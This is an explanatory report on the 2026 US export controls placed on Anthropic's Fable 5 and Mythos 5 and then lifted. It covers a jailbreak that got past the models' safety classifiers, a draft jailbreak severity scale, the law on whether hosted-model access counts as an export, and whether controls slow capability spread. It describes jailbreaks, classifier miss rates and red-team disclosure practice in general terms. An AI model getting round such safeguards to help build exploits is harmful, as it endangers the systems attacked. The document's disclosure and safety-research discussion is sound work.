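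Mythos 5 came back first, although it had fewer safeguards. This order makes sense because the department said it had assessed the risk of diversion, meaning that the technology reaches someone who shouldn't have it. Limiting access to a short list of known organisations keeps that risk low, even if the model will build exploits for them. Fable 5 was available to anybody with an account, so its safety depended on the classifiers that Amazon had got past.

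The list solved the problem that had caused the total shutdown, because Anthropic now had to check only whether each user worked for an approved organisation, not the user's nationality. It also gave the Commerce Department a say over Anthropic's individual customers. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time" and to reconsider the licence requirements if circumstances changed, which probably made it hard for a hospital or a power company to plan around the model.

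The department lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on July 1. Anthropic restored it on its own services first and promised to restore it as quickly as possible through the cloud companies that resell it. Mythos 5 returned for the approved US organisations, while Anthropic kept negotiating access for its other Glasswing partners, including the foreign ones. Lutnick wrote on X that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", which suggests he thought the release needed the government's consent.

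CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* quotes Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under George W. Bush. Padilla welcomed the outcome but called the episode an example of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking". He noted that the agency that had stopped Fable and Mythos was also letting companies sell high-end AI chips to China in exchange for a share of the proceeds.

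### What Anthropic changed and promised

The main technical change was a new classifier aimed at the technique in Amazon's report. Anthropic says it blocks that technique in over 99 percent of cases. CyberScoop gave the figure as 99.9 percent, which Anthropic's announcement doesn't support. The difference matters to an attacker who can retry, because the classifier would miss one attempt in 100 at 99 percent and one in 1,000 at 99.9 percent. According to Anthropic, what still gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker.

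The new classifier also blocked more requests by mistake. If Anthropic's comparison is right, ordinary users gained very little from it, because it blocks help that anyone can get from Haiku 4.5. But it did give both sides a way to end the dispute.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, examined the safeguards before and after the change. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong". Resilient Cyber wrote that CAISI had also verified the 99 percent figure, but Anthropic claims only the general verdict. That verdict comes from Anthropic's own announcement, made as the company and the government were settling their differences, though it would have been foolish for Anthropic to risk a false claim about a government laboratory that week.

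Anthropic also made four commitments to the government:

- Before it releases a model that materially advances abilities relevant to national security, it will give designated agencies early access to the model and its safeguards, and assign technical staff to help with the testing.
- It will quickly tell agencies about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, let them test the new safeguards it builds in response, and show them its threat reports before publication.
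- It will set up teams for joint research and provide computing power for government testing.
- It will work with the government and other developers on a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

The first two commitments would have changed the events of June 11 and 12 the most. Agencies would have tested the safeguards themselves before the release, and Amazon's report could have gone to people who already knew the model. But the commitments don't settle what happens if an agency objects to a model's release after testing it. Lutnick wrote in his June 26 letter that Anthropic also agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the two models, but he didn't elaborate.

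### Kessler's testimony

In July Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department under secretary who runs BIS, confirmed at a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing that the order had not gone through an interagency review, and said it hadn't needed one (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences. Kessler said "is informed" letters don't necessarily follow the same process and need no formal sign-off from those departments.

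Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Washington State, asked whether Jassy's call had prompted the letter. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had raised concerns. He said the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own assessment of how risky it was to let the model spread. When members pressed him on whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said another part of the department did that work, and named CAISI.

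If CAISI's assessment was the basis for the order, that answer is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's report that CAISI's researchers later called even the original safeguards extraordinarily strong. The department may have thought that the safeguards would rarely fail but that a failure would be disastrous. Or CAISI may have formed its view of the safeguards only after June 12. Kessler's testimony doesn't settle which explanation is right.

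Ami Bera, a California Democrat, asked Kessler whether the government could compel the next developer to share its model, since the executive order makes sharing voluntary. Kessler replied that companies now know that BIS has "tools at our disposal" to restrict a model's spread if its developer doesn't follow the order's process. In June, an official had told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration. One person familiar with the matter called this "a de-facto licensing regime", a description that Kessler's reply does little to contradict.

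Ben Murphy, a non-resident fellow at the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told Nolan's readers in June that the order might make laboratories less open with the government about their models. A company has a reason not to circulate a report of a narrow flaw if it expects the report to lead to a shutdown.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Much of the June dispute was about the word "jailbreak", which officials and Anthropic used for the same finding but with very different degrees of danger in mind. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic proposed a remedy by publishing a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale (CJS). Its levels are CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical), each meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

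An assessor scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The output is at expert level, or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | The technique works on one vulnerability | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
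| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public, or might as well be |

Capability gain concerns skill at hacking and ease of weaponization concerns skill at using language models, so a jailbreak can score high on one and low on the other. For example, a jailbreak might help an experienced hacker a great deal, but only an expert in prompting could use it.

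The calculation then runs:

total = capability gain + breadth + ease of weaponization + discoverability

If the capability gain is zero, the assessor rates the finding CJS-0 without scoring the other three factors. Otherwise, the assessor converts the total score into a minimum level. Assessors may raise that level, for example because the model revealed a critical flaw in widely used software or because a fix is unlikely soon, but Anthropic doesn't allow them to lower it.

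*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes some of the company's worked examples of jailbreak ratings. A publicly shared prompt that turns off a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is rated CJS-4. Getting a model to explain a standard database attack that common tutorials already teach is rated CJS-0, as is getting one to find Log4Shell today.

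### Scoring Amazon's jailbreak

In Anthropic's tests, weaker models also found the vulnerabilities in Amazon's finding and reproduced the one exploit demonstration. If those tests are right, the jailbreak added no capability and rates CJS-0 on the scale.

The other criteria would have been less favorable to Anthropic, though they don't count if the capability gain is zero. The technique worked on several vulnerabilities, so its breadth was probably above zero. Anthropic officials told the administration that the jailbreak was relatively simple, which helps the company's case on capability gain but would raise the score for ease of weaponization. Discoverability would be low if Amazon and the government kept the technique to themselves, and higher if a China-linked group really had it.

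The rating therefore depends entirely on whether an assessor scores what Amazon's researchers actually obtained, which gives zero, or what the technique could probably obtain from a model this strong, which might not be zero. Anthropic and the government disagreed on this point. The draft's criterion is how far "a single successful jailbreak" takes an attacker, which favours the narrower reading. A fair test of the wider reading would be to try the technique on flaws that only Mythos-class models can find and see whether the classifiers still fail.

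With the scale, officials would at least have known what to ask on June 12. Anthropic said that evening that other public models could find the vulnerabilities in the demonstration it had seen. CAISI could have given officials a first answer by testing those models before the order went out or within a few days.

If the severity of a jailbreak depends on what it gives an attacker beyond what other available models offer, then jailbreaks on every other model become less severe whenever a company releases a capable model with weak safeguards. This correctly measures what one jailbreak adds to an attacker's options. But if every developer reasons this way, each can point to the others' models, and no jailbreak looks serious even as attackers' abilities keep growing.

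### Who uses the scale, and what critics say

Anthropic is drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, so the company whose report set off the shutdown is now helping to write the rules for rating such reports. Anthropic already uses the scale's vocabulary for its own models. In September, it said it had found no critical-severity jailbreak of Fable 5.1. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reported that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading AI developers, had proposed a similar system in November. The system, which is still a proposal, grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which are close to three of Anthropic's four criteria.

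The main worry in Resilient Cyber's critique is that a scale owned by the companies whose models it rates will have trouble winning trust, much as a scale for software flaws would if software vendors ran it. The author would prefer that it be run by a body such as OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance and is already developing its own AI Vulnerability Scoring System. The author discloses being a founding member of that project. Its other founding members include people from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the National Security Agency, so the two efforts could plausibly merge. The project covers many kinds of AI flaw besides jailbreaks, such as tampering with a model's training data.

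The same article warns against trusting the number too much. Anthropic modelled its scale on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. For years the US government set repair deadlines largely by those scores, even though they don't show whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether an attacker can reach the affected machine. A recent federal directive replaced that practice with a decision process that considers such facts. Jailbreak scores could mislead in the same way, because the CJS scale rates the technique, not what the model is connected to. A jailbroken customer-service chatbot could get the same level as a jailbroken agent with access to a company's live systems.

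On June 26, before Anthropic published anything, CNAS proposed its own four criteria for assessing jailbreaks: universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion. Universality, unlocks and diffusion correspond roughly to breadth, capability gain and discoverability in Anthropic's scale. Depth, which that scale lacks, is whether a jailbreak works in a single exchange, in a longer conversation, or throughout a long task that an agent carries out alone. It would be a useful addition, since Anthropic worries most about long agentic tasks. CNAS also wants government agencies to reproduce each jailbreak, test it on other companies' models and match the response to the severity, from a simple patch up to cutting off public access. Anthropic's draft doesn't cover when a government should restrict a model. The company promises only to begin countermeasures immediately once it has confirmed a jailbreak of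 the most severe class.

People who find jailbreaks also have trouble reporting them. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Gleave draws on experience at FAR.AI, which tests models for many of the leading developers before release. Developers listen to its reports, but they dispute how severe the findings are, set their own timetables for fixes and don't guarantee that they will act. Independent researchers may be afraid to report anything, because looking for harmful outputs breaks the developers' terms of use and legal protections for security research may not cover jailbreaks. Anthropic has since opened a HackerOne programme for reports on Fable 5 and says that it is creating a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock. A published scale lets researchers dispute a specific score, but as long as Anthropic does the scoring, it can still set the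 capability gain at zero and close the report.

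## Is using a hosted model an export under US law?

The Commerce Department's June order was lawful only if Anthropic was exporting something. Shipping a chip to Shanghai is clearly an export. But when someone in Toronto types a question and a server in the United States answers, the model hasn't moved, and it's hard to say what Anthropic has exported. No court has decided the question. Most of the lawyers who have written about the order doubt at least part of its legal basis, although some parts are much easier to defend than others.

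### The two powers behind the order

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter of June 12 required a licence for any export or transfer of the two models, including deemed exports, according to the copy quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Heal Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026) lists the acts covered: taking a model out of the United States, sending it from one foreign country to another, transferring it within a foreign country, and releasing it to a foreign person inside the United States. All four involve moving a model or giving it to someone else, and the list does not include using one.

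Lutnick cited two legal powers, one of which was the EAR's *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)*. Under it, BIS can tell a company that it needs a licence for "specific exports" because of an unacceptable risk that they will reach military intelligence in Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia, Syria or Venezuela. The section defines a military-intelligence user narrowly, as an intelligence or reconnaissance organisation of the armed services or national guard, such as Russia's GRU. Civilian spy agencies fall under a different section.

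BIS normally uses "is informed" letters to control sales to particular customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that Commerce has fairly regularly sent them to American exporters of chips and chipmaking equipment to require licences for sales to specific Chinese companies that may be involved in weapons of mass destruction. Broader public restrictions often follow. The letter to Anthropic instead named two products and covered every foreign person.

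The government has an answer to this because the rule covers "diversion", which means BIS doesn't have to show that the first recipient is a spy. A GRU officer could open an account through a front company in a friendly country, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government a factual basis for finding a risk. A control on customers in many countries could therefore be reasonable.

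A ban on all foreign persons is still a poor fit. It covered Anthropic's Canadian and British employees, whose identities the company knew, but not an American customer who might pass an answer to the GRU. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose. The section also requires BIS to review licence applications with a presumption of denial, which makes sense for Russian military intelligence but would also have applied to a British hospital.

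Lutnick's other legal authority was 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used it before, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Section 4817, in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, directs the president to run an interagency process that identifies emerging technologies essential to national security. The process must include public notice and comment. The commerce secretary then controls exports of those technologies and may use interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required for export".

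Congress expressly allowed "is informed" letters, but on a plain reading only for technology that the agencies have already identified. The four House members who wrote to Lutnick in June asked whether he had followed that process and, if not, why he thought he could skip it. According to S&P Global, Jeffrey Kessler of BIS testified in July that such letters need no interagency review. That may explain why other departments didn't have to sign the letter, but not how Fable 5 and Mythos 5 became identified technologies.

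The government could argue that an interim control would be useless if it had to wait for public comment. That is a fair policy argument, but Congress attached the interim controls to technology "identified pursuant to" a process that includes public comment. The law also requires the secretary to consider the likely users and which countries the United States already restricts when setting the level of control. A uniform worldwide rule is hard to reconcile with that requirement.

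### Two definitions of export

Both powers apply only to exports and similar transfers, so even a valid finding of risk isn't enough on its own. BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* defines an export to someone abroad as an actual shipment or transmission of an item out of the United States, in any manner. For a foreign person in the United States, an export is the release or transfer of technology or source code, which is called a deemed export.

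The law treats a deemed export as going to the recipient's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) gives the example of an American who shares controlled biological information with a Canadian in a Manhattan office, which counts as an export to Canada. BIS's *Deemed exports* explains that the rule doesn't apply if the recipient is a naturalised citizen or permanent resident of the United States.

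Under BIS's *§ 734.15 Release*, a release happens when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals technology or source code, or when someone exchanges either with a foreign person orally or in writing. For example, a foreign engineer receives a release by reading a car's confidential design, but usually not by driving the finished car.

Applied to a hosted model, the definitions work out roughly as follows:

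| What Anthropic might export | Foreign person in the United States | User abroad | Main problem for the June order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Probably a deemed export if the person gets access to them | An export if the files leave the country | Users never receive the weights |
| Outputs | A deemed export if the answer contains controlled technology | An export if the answer contains controlled technology | Lutnick identified no controlled technology in the answers |
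| Access | A deemed export only if use reveals technology or source code | An export only if an item leaves the country | The model stays on the server |

### Weights and the AI Diffusion Rule

Weights fit the definitions best. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* concludes that giving someone access to weights is probably a release of technology. If one of his two powers applied, Lutnick could therefore make a good case for requiring a licence before a foreign employee handled Fable 5's weights.

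However, his letter referred to the "models", not their weights. Mayer Brown notes that Commerce had never before treated a model itself as controlled technology. The EAR's definition of technology includes the word "models", but that wording dates from at least 1996 and does not refer to AI.

Even the Biden administration's ambitious *AI Diffusion Rule*, which BIS issued in January 2025, had the narrower aim of controlling the export of model weights rather than foreigners' use of American computers. It created a new entry on the BIS control list, 4E091, for the weights of certain advanced closed models. It also addressed cloud companies that rent out computing power for training such models. The rule warned that if a customer had its headquarters outside a list of approved countries, there was a substantial risk that the finished weights would go abroad without a licence, and that the cloud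 company would have aided the violation. BIS told cloud companies to ask such customers about their plans.

The conflicting accounts of the rule's end are fairly easy to reconcile. Rozenshtein says Trump rescinded it immediately on taking office, which is about four months too early. The Harvard essay cites a BIS press release of May 13, 2025 as the rescission, but Just Security more carefully describes the release as an announcement that Commerce "would rescind" the rule. In June 2026, Mayer Brown still described the rule as one that the administration had a policy of not enforcing, which matches Baker McKenzie's account that the text had stayed in the EAR. The control on weights had therefore gone unenforced for over a year when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, whatever its formal status.

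He didn't need it for section 744.22, which covers any item subject to the EAR, whether or not it is on the control list. Reviving the entry also wouldn't have solved his main problem, because a list entry can establish that BIS controls the weights, but Anthropic doesn't send weights to a customer who asks Fable 5 a question.

### Outputs

Anthropic does send the customer the model's answer. The 2018 act defines technology as information "necessary" to develop, produce or use a commodity, software or other technology, while the EAR uses the slightly different word "required". Neither definition depends on who or what wrote the information. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that a missile guidance schematic is as dangerous in a chat window as in a leaked document, and that existing law clearly covers both.

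In the wolfSSL example, if a foreign user got a model to write the certificate forger, the instructions might count as technology for building the kind of cyberattack software that the EAR controls. An explanation of the missing length check probably wouldn't, since the published fix already contains it. This theory also avoids the argument about release, because the user plainly receives the text.

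The Law Reform Institute, a research group whose staff wrote the Just Security article, tested models from four leading American developers with help from an expert who had classified military items for the State Department. In response to ordinary requests, without jailbreaks, all the models produced information in at least one category that would probably need authorisation under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the State Department's separate rules for military technology. Nobody built anything from the answers to check whether they were correct, so the test is stronger evidence of a legal problem than of a military risk.

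If the institute is right, the legal responsibility falls mainly on developers. The EAR defines the exporter as the person in the United States with authority to determine and control what goes abroad, and a developer controls its hosted model. Civil liability is also strict, so an exporter can be liable without being careless. If a user jailbreaks Fable 5, Anthropic could still be liable for the answer. A classifier that misses one harmful request in 100 may be very good security, but each miss could be an unlicensed export under this theory.

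A classifier could not easily apply the rules either. An expert may need hours to decide whether a piece of technical information falls under them. The result then depends on the recipient's nationality and location. The same text may need no licence for a Canadian in Canada, but it would count as a deemed export if a South African read it in the United States, and the law might forbid a Russian in Russia to receive it at all. Blocking everything that might be controlled would make the model much less useful for ordinary engineering.

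The theory also creates a problem for safety testing. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that many of the best biosecurity experts are foreign, and that the EAR covers proprietary information on producing ricin or Nipah virus. If a team tests a model by asking for such information, it may be exporting that information to its own British or Canadian members. Many transfers to close allies need no licence under the EAR. When a licence is needed, getting it can take a month or more, while laboratories often want to finish an evaluation within weeks. OpenAI asked the White House in October 2025 for a general authorisation to cover this work.

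Treating outputs as exports is probably the government's best route to controlling a hosted model, but it doesn't justify the order Lutnick sent. He didn't say which controlled items the models' answers would help anyone develop, and most of what Fable 5 writes has nothing to do with controlled items. Rozenshtein, who considers the theory arguable, thinks a ban on all foreign use would have to be justified as preventive, on the grounds that Anthropic's filters were too weak to stop dangerous answers. Whether they were too weak depends on the disputed facts about Amazon's jailbreak. The order also applied before a user had asked for anything, so the Harvard essay classes the answers as only potentially available, and BIS has said that potential access isn't a release.

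### Access

BIS said this in the 2016 rule that adopted its current definition of export. A quick look at an item, it explained, doesn't always count as a release. Potential access doesn't count either, because it reveals none of the underlying technology. A foreign visitor who glimpses a machine in a factory may therefore have received no technology. A Fable 5 user sees even less, since the weights, architecture and source code are hidden.

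BIS has also treated cloud computing as a service, which the EAR doesn't cover. Mayer Brown lists three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which BIS said that remote use of software isn't an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. Companies across the industry rely on these opinions, which were still on the BIS website when the firm wrote at the end of June. BIS can change its position, and the officials who wrote the opinions weren't thinking of software that can hack into a bank on its own. But a company that had followed published guidance for 17 years had little reason to expect a letter threatening "prompt criminal and civil penalties".

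The government's most plausible reply is that access to a hosted model may still give away the technology, though more slowly, if a Chinese laboratory can use it to copy the model's abilities through distillation. Anthropic can't easily dismiss this danger, since it has often complained about distillation.

The Harvard essay responds with an analogy to object code, the compiled form of a program. An expert can sometimes work out the source code from object code, with difficulty, but BIS still excludes object code from the definition of a deemed export. If handing over object code isn't a release despite the chance of reverse engineering, it is hard to see why the chance of distillation should make answering a question a release.

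This argument is good for a Canadian engineer in San Francisco but weaker for one in Toronto, because the exclusion appears only in the definition for foreign persons inside the United States. Sending object code out of the country is a transmission of an item, which BIS can control. For users abroad, Anthropic's better argument is that no copy of the model leaves the United States in any form.

The distillation argument also proves less than the government needs. Copying a model takes answers in bulk, so the argument could support limits on suspicious volumes or on accounts linked to foreign laboratories, but a single answer to a nurse in Leeds is almost no help in copying the model. Distillation also produces a different set of weights that imitates some of the original's behaviour, and it isn't obvious that the answers ever "reveal" the original technology in BIS's sense.

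If accepted, the access theory would greatly affect companies that build on these models. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised customers to look for every internal tool, automated agent or sales platform that might send a request to either model. If a foreign contractor could trigger such a request, even indirectly, the customer might be making a deemed export. Mayer Brown warned that the same reasoning could extend to other AI products sold through the cloud, particularly security tools that find vulnerabilities.

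Lutnick's letter may not have covered access. In a post quoted by Gizmodo, Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce Department adviser now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, called it "so badly drafted it might not restrict API/chatbot access at all". (An API lets a customer's software use a model.) On his reading, Anthropic could have kept serving its customers and restricted only transfers of the model itself.

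Lutnick evidently meant more than that. In his June 26 letter, he wrote that safeguards now allowed certain trusted partners "to access" Mythos 5 and that exports to them no longer needed a licence, according to Reddie (2026). He was treating access and export as the same thing. Anthropic would have risked criminal penalties by testing the narrower reading.

### The exemption for published software

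Anthropic might have had another defence, because published software and technology fall outside the EAR. BIS's *§ 734.7 Published* defines "published" as made available to the public without restrictions on further dissemination, and gives as one example a subscription open to any individual who wants the information. Fable 5 was available to anyone with an account, and the Harvard essay calls the exemption "a plausible out".

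The defence that Fable 5 counts as published looks fairly weak. Journal subscribers receive the article and can pass it on, but Fable 5's subscribers never receive the model. Anthropic would be arguing both that it had published a model whose weights it guards closely and that users get no part of that model. The defence hardly applies to Mythos 5, which was open only to selected partners. The exemption fits open-weight models much better, which is consistent with the Diffusion Rule covering only closed weights.

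Some of a model's answers only repeat public information and would be exempt, but others combine scattered facts into something nobody has published. Just Security's article argues that public access to a model doesn't make its answers "published," since the developer sends each answer to one person.

### Could another law have covered access?

Sanctions law covers more than exports. The Treasury Department's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) enforces sanctions under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which also covers transactions and dealings in foreign-owned property. OFAC's Russia sanctions already restrict certain "cloud-based services". If a customer is under sanctions, the government has much less need to prove that a model's answer is an export.

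But OFAC couldn't simply have sent Lutnick's letter itself, because it has no direct equivalent of the "is informed" power. The Harvard essay considers an executive order on foreign threats to American communications technology as a possible basis, but that order was designed for imports and requires officials to determine which countries or persons are adversaries. Applying it to everyone, including allies such as Canada and Japan, would be strange.

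IEEPA also contains the Berman Amendment, which stops the president from using the statute to restrict "informational materials". Lutnick based the June order partly on section 4817, his emerging-technology power, and Congress barred the secretary from using that section to control anything the amendment protects. The Harvard essay's claim that the EAR lacks this limit is therefore too simple for the June order. If Fable 5 or its answers count as informational materials, Lutnick can't use section 4817 to control them. The military-intelligence rule might still apply, since BIS based its military-intelligence controls on other parts of the 2018 act.

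In those parts, BIS also prohibits Americans from certain activities in support of military-intelligence users, even when nothing is exported. This would have been a more natural basis for stopping Anthropic from serving the GRU, because the prohibition applies whether or not a prompt and an answer amount to an export. It wouldn't have supported a worldwide ban, since most foreigners have nothing to do with military intelligence.

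Congress could fix this most directly by giving BIS the missing power. The Remote Access Security Act would do so by extending export controls to foreign persons' remote use of controlled American items. The House passed the bill in January 2026, and it was still pending on June 30, according to Mayer Brown. Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both read the bill as evidence that BIS doesn't already have this power. It is reasonable to infer that the House believed this, though legislators sometimes pass a bill to settle a doubt about existing law.

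Even if the bill had given Lutnick power over remote access, he would still have had to connect the June order's worldwide ban to military intelligence in ten countries, or show that the agencies had identified the models as an emerging technology. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead publish a control under 0Y521, a temporary category on its control list, once it knows which technical features concern it. Developers would then at least know the threshold before releasing a model.

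### Are code and weights speech?

A new statute would still have to comply with the First Amendment, and courts considered much the same problem when the government used export licences to control encryption. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*, a mathematician wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program. In 1999, a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning that he needed official permission before publishing. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case before more judges, but the government relaxed its rules first. In *Junger v. Daley*, the Sixth Circuit held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It sent the case back to the lower court without deciding whether the export rules were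 valid.

These rulings offer limited help to a developer that wants to export weights. Both courts relied on the fact that people write source code partly for other people to read. Weights are billions of learned numbers, and nobody reads them to learn the developer's ideas. A developer could argue that its training choices are expressive and that the weights record them, but a court could easily treat the weights as a machine part.

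A model's answers are a better candidate for First Amendment protection, because they are mostly ordinary language that a person has asked to read. The First Amendment protects readers as well as speakers, so a user might have a claim even if a model has no right to speak. Requiring a licence for every answer to a foreigner would restrict an enormous amount of harmless text. A rule limited to working exploits would be much easier to defend, because such code does damage when someone runs it, even if it also expresses ideas.

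The courts may not settle this soon, because governments can end such cases by changing the rules. *Defense Distributed et al v. United States Department of State et al* (2023), a federal case in Texas, concerned export restrictions on files for 3-D printed guns. The plaintiffs asked for a preliminary injunction in May 2021. Before the court ruled on the request, the government argued that the case was moot, meaning there was nothing left to decide, because the State Department no longer regulated the files.

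### *Legion LegalTech v. United States*

The challenge to the June order ended similarly. Legion LegalTech, an American legal-technology company with employees in Canada, sued the government in federal court in Washington on June 23, 2026. The company, an Anthropic customer, called Fable 5 "integral to building and operating its platform", according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion asked the judge to vacate the order and signalled it would seek an injunction against enforcing it.

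Legion claimed that the order exceeded the government's powers under both the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and IEEPA. Challengers in export cases need a claim this serious. The 2018 act exempts BIS's decisions from most of the usual rules for judicial review of government agencies, so showing that an official reasoned badly isn't enough. Legion also argued that Fable 5 and its answers were informational materials, which would have made its case a test of the Berman Amendment.

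The government withdrew the order a week after the complaint, and Legion then dropped the suit. Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer, a lawyer at Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion, said the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process" (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, 2026).

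Continuing the case would have been difficult. The D.C. Circuit (2007), which would have heard any appeal by Legion, had considered an earlier export case in which the State Department had a policy of refusing a company's licence applications. The department ended the policy while the appeal was pending, so the court dismissed the appeal as moot and vacated the lower court's judgment. Judges can make an exception if the government is likely to repeat what it did. Legion might have qualified, but it withdrew before a judge had to decide.

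Lutnick lifted the controls without giving up any of his legal position. In a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he announced that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for any export of the models, "including deemed export or deemed reexport". He based the decision on a new evaluation of the diversion risks, not on doubt about whether using a hosted model is an export.

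## Can export controls stop capabilities from spreading?

Even a lawful export control is useful only if it keeps a dangerous capability from the people it targets, or at least delays them. Governments have done this fairly well with machines that few factories can build, but poorly with software. Frontier models need scarce chips, but the finished model is a set of files, like other software.

### The case for controls

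The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2025), a Washington think tank, wants export controls to focus on chokepoints: chips, the networks that link them, advanced memory and knowledge of how to build models. It aims to delay China's frontier AI rather than stop it permanently. Meanwhile, the United States would supply its allies and put its own models to use faster than China could.

Delay is especially valuable in cybersecurity because defenders can use the time for repairs. wolfSSL's developers released their fix before the public could use a model like Mythos Preview, and each further month that criminals lack such a model gives more device owners a chance to install the fix. Even Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), who argue in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that denying models to rivals doesn't work, accept that a Mythos-class model could give a hostile actor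 real advantages against banks and infrastructure if its safeguards failed.

Export controls should work best on scarce, physical goods. A laboratory that wants 10,000 chips must have each one delivered, whereas a stolen copy of a model's weights can be duplicated 10,000 times at almost no cost. The main historical success also involved a good deal of hardware. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies restricted high-technology sales to the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom, and ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* judges that "for all intents and purposes, it worked".

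China's chip industry offers some support for the same view. The House Select Committee on China reports that the country still can't make frontier AI chips at the scale or quality it wants because its chipmaking equipment is weak. The committee says Chinese developers therefore have weaker chips and lagging models, and depend on foreign cloud computing.

But physical controls also have gaps. *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), another Washington think tank, reports that Chinese firms are starting to make near-frontier chips with older lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. China has several hundred of these machines, and AEI expects them to produce millions of high-end processor dies for Huawei's AI chips in 2026. AEI wants tighter controls, so it has a reason to stress the danger. If its estimate is right, though, chip controls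 delay China less than they used to.

Developers can also get more out of the chips they have. According to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), controls seem to have limited Chinese companies' computing power, but DeepSeek still built highly competitive open-weight models, helped by the wider shift towards more efficient algorithms and model designs. Graylin and Rosenwasser say that the gap between the United States and China narrowed during three years of tightening chip controls, and that the controls may have caused this by pushing China to build cheaper models and give them away.

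The narrowing gap is weaker evidence against export controls than it seems, because nobody knows how fast Chinese laboratories would have moved with unlimited Nvidia chips. The most defensible position seems to be that of an August article in Just Security, which argues that controls, particularly those on chipmaking equipment, still impose real costs and delays but can no longer determine which country leads in AI.

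### How far behind are the substitutes?

Withholding a model from attackers helps only until they can get one that is about as good. In July 2026, the International Center for Law & Economics' *Open Models, Closed Minds* suggested that open-weight models may trail the leading closed ones by "quarters rather than years", which would mean roughly six to nine months. This is a judgement about general ability, not a measurement, and it is based on one release, the Chinese laboratory Moonshot's latest open-weight model, Kimi K3.

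Graylin and Rosenwasser put the best Chinese models "at or near the frontier". Some of their evidence comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many companies' models. Chinese open-weight models had under 2 percent of its traffic in late 2024 and about 61 percent of usage among the top models in 2026. But customers often choose a model because it is cheap, and those who buy directly from Anthropic or OpenAI don't appear in OpenRouter's figures. The figures are evidence that Chinese models are popular, but they don't measure capabilities such as hacking into a bank.

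In cybersecurity, the gap depends heavily on the task. There was apparently no gap on the flaws in Amazon's June report, because Anthropic found that the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify them too. On harder tasks, a few months can make a large difference. In Anthropic's Firefox test, Opus 4.8 rarely built a working exploit, while Mythos 5 usually did. By September, Opus 5, which is far more widely available than Mythos, succeeded about half the time. A rival's models, if six months behind, could therefore go from nearly useless at building browser exploits to good at it in one release. However, all three of these models come from Anthropic, and a Chinese lab may not improve at the same pace.

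Measurements also go out of date quickly. An article in Lawfare, a website on national security law, discusses a report that examined Chinese open-weight models from mid-April alongside GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos 5. Three months later, Kimi K3 appeared to be a significant advance on those Chinese models.

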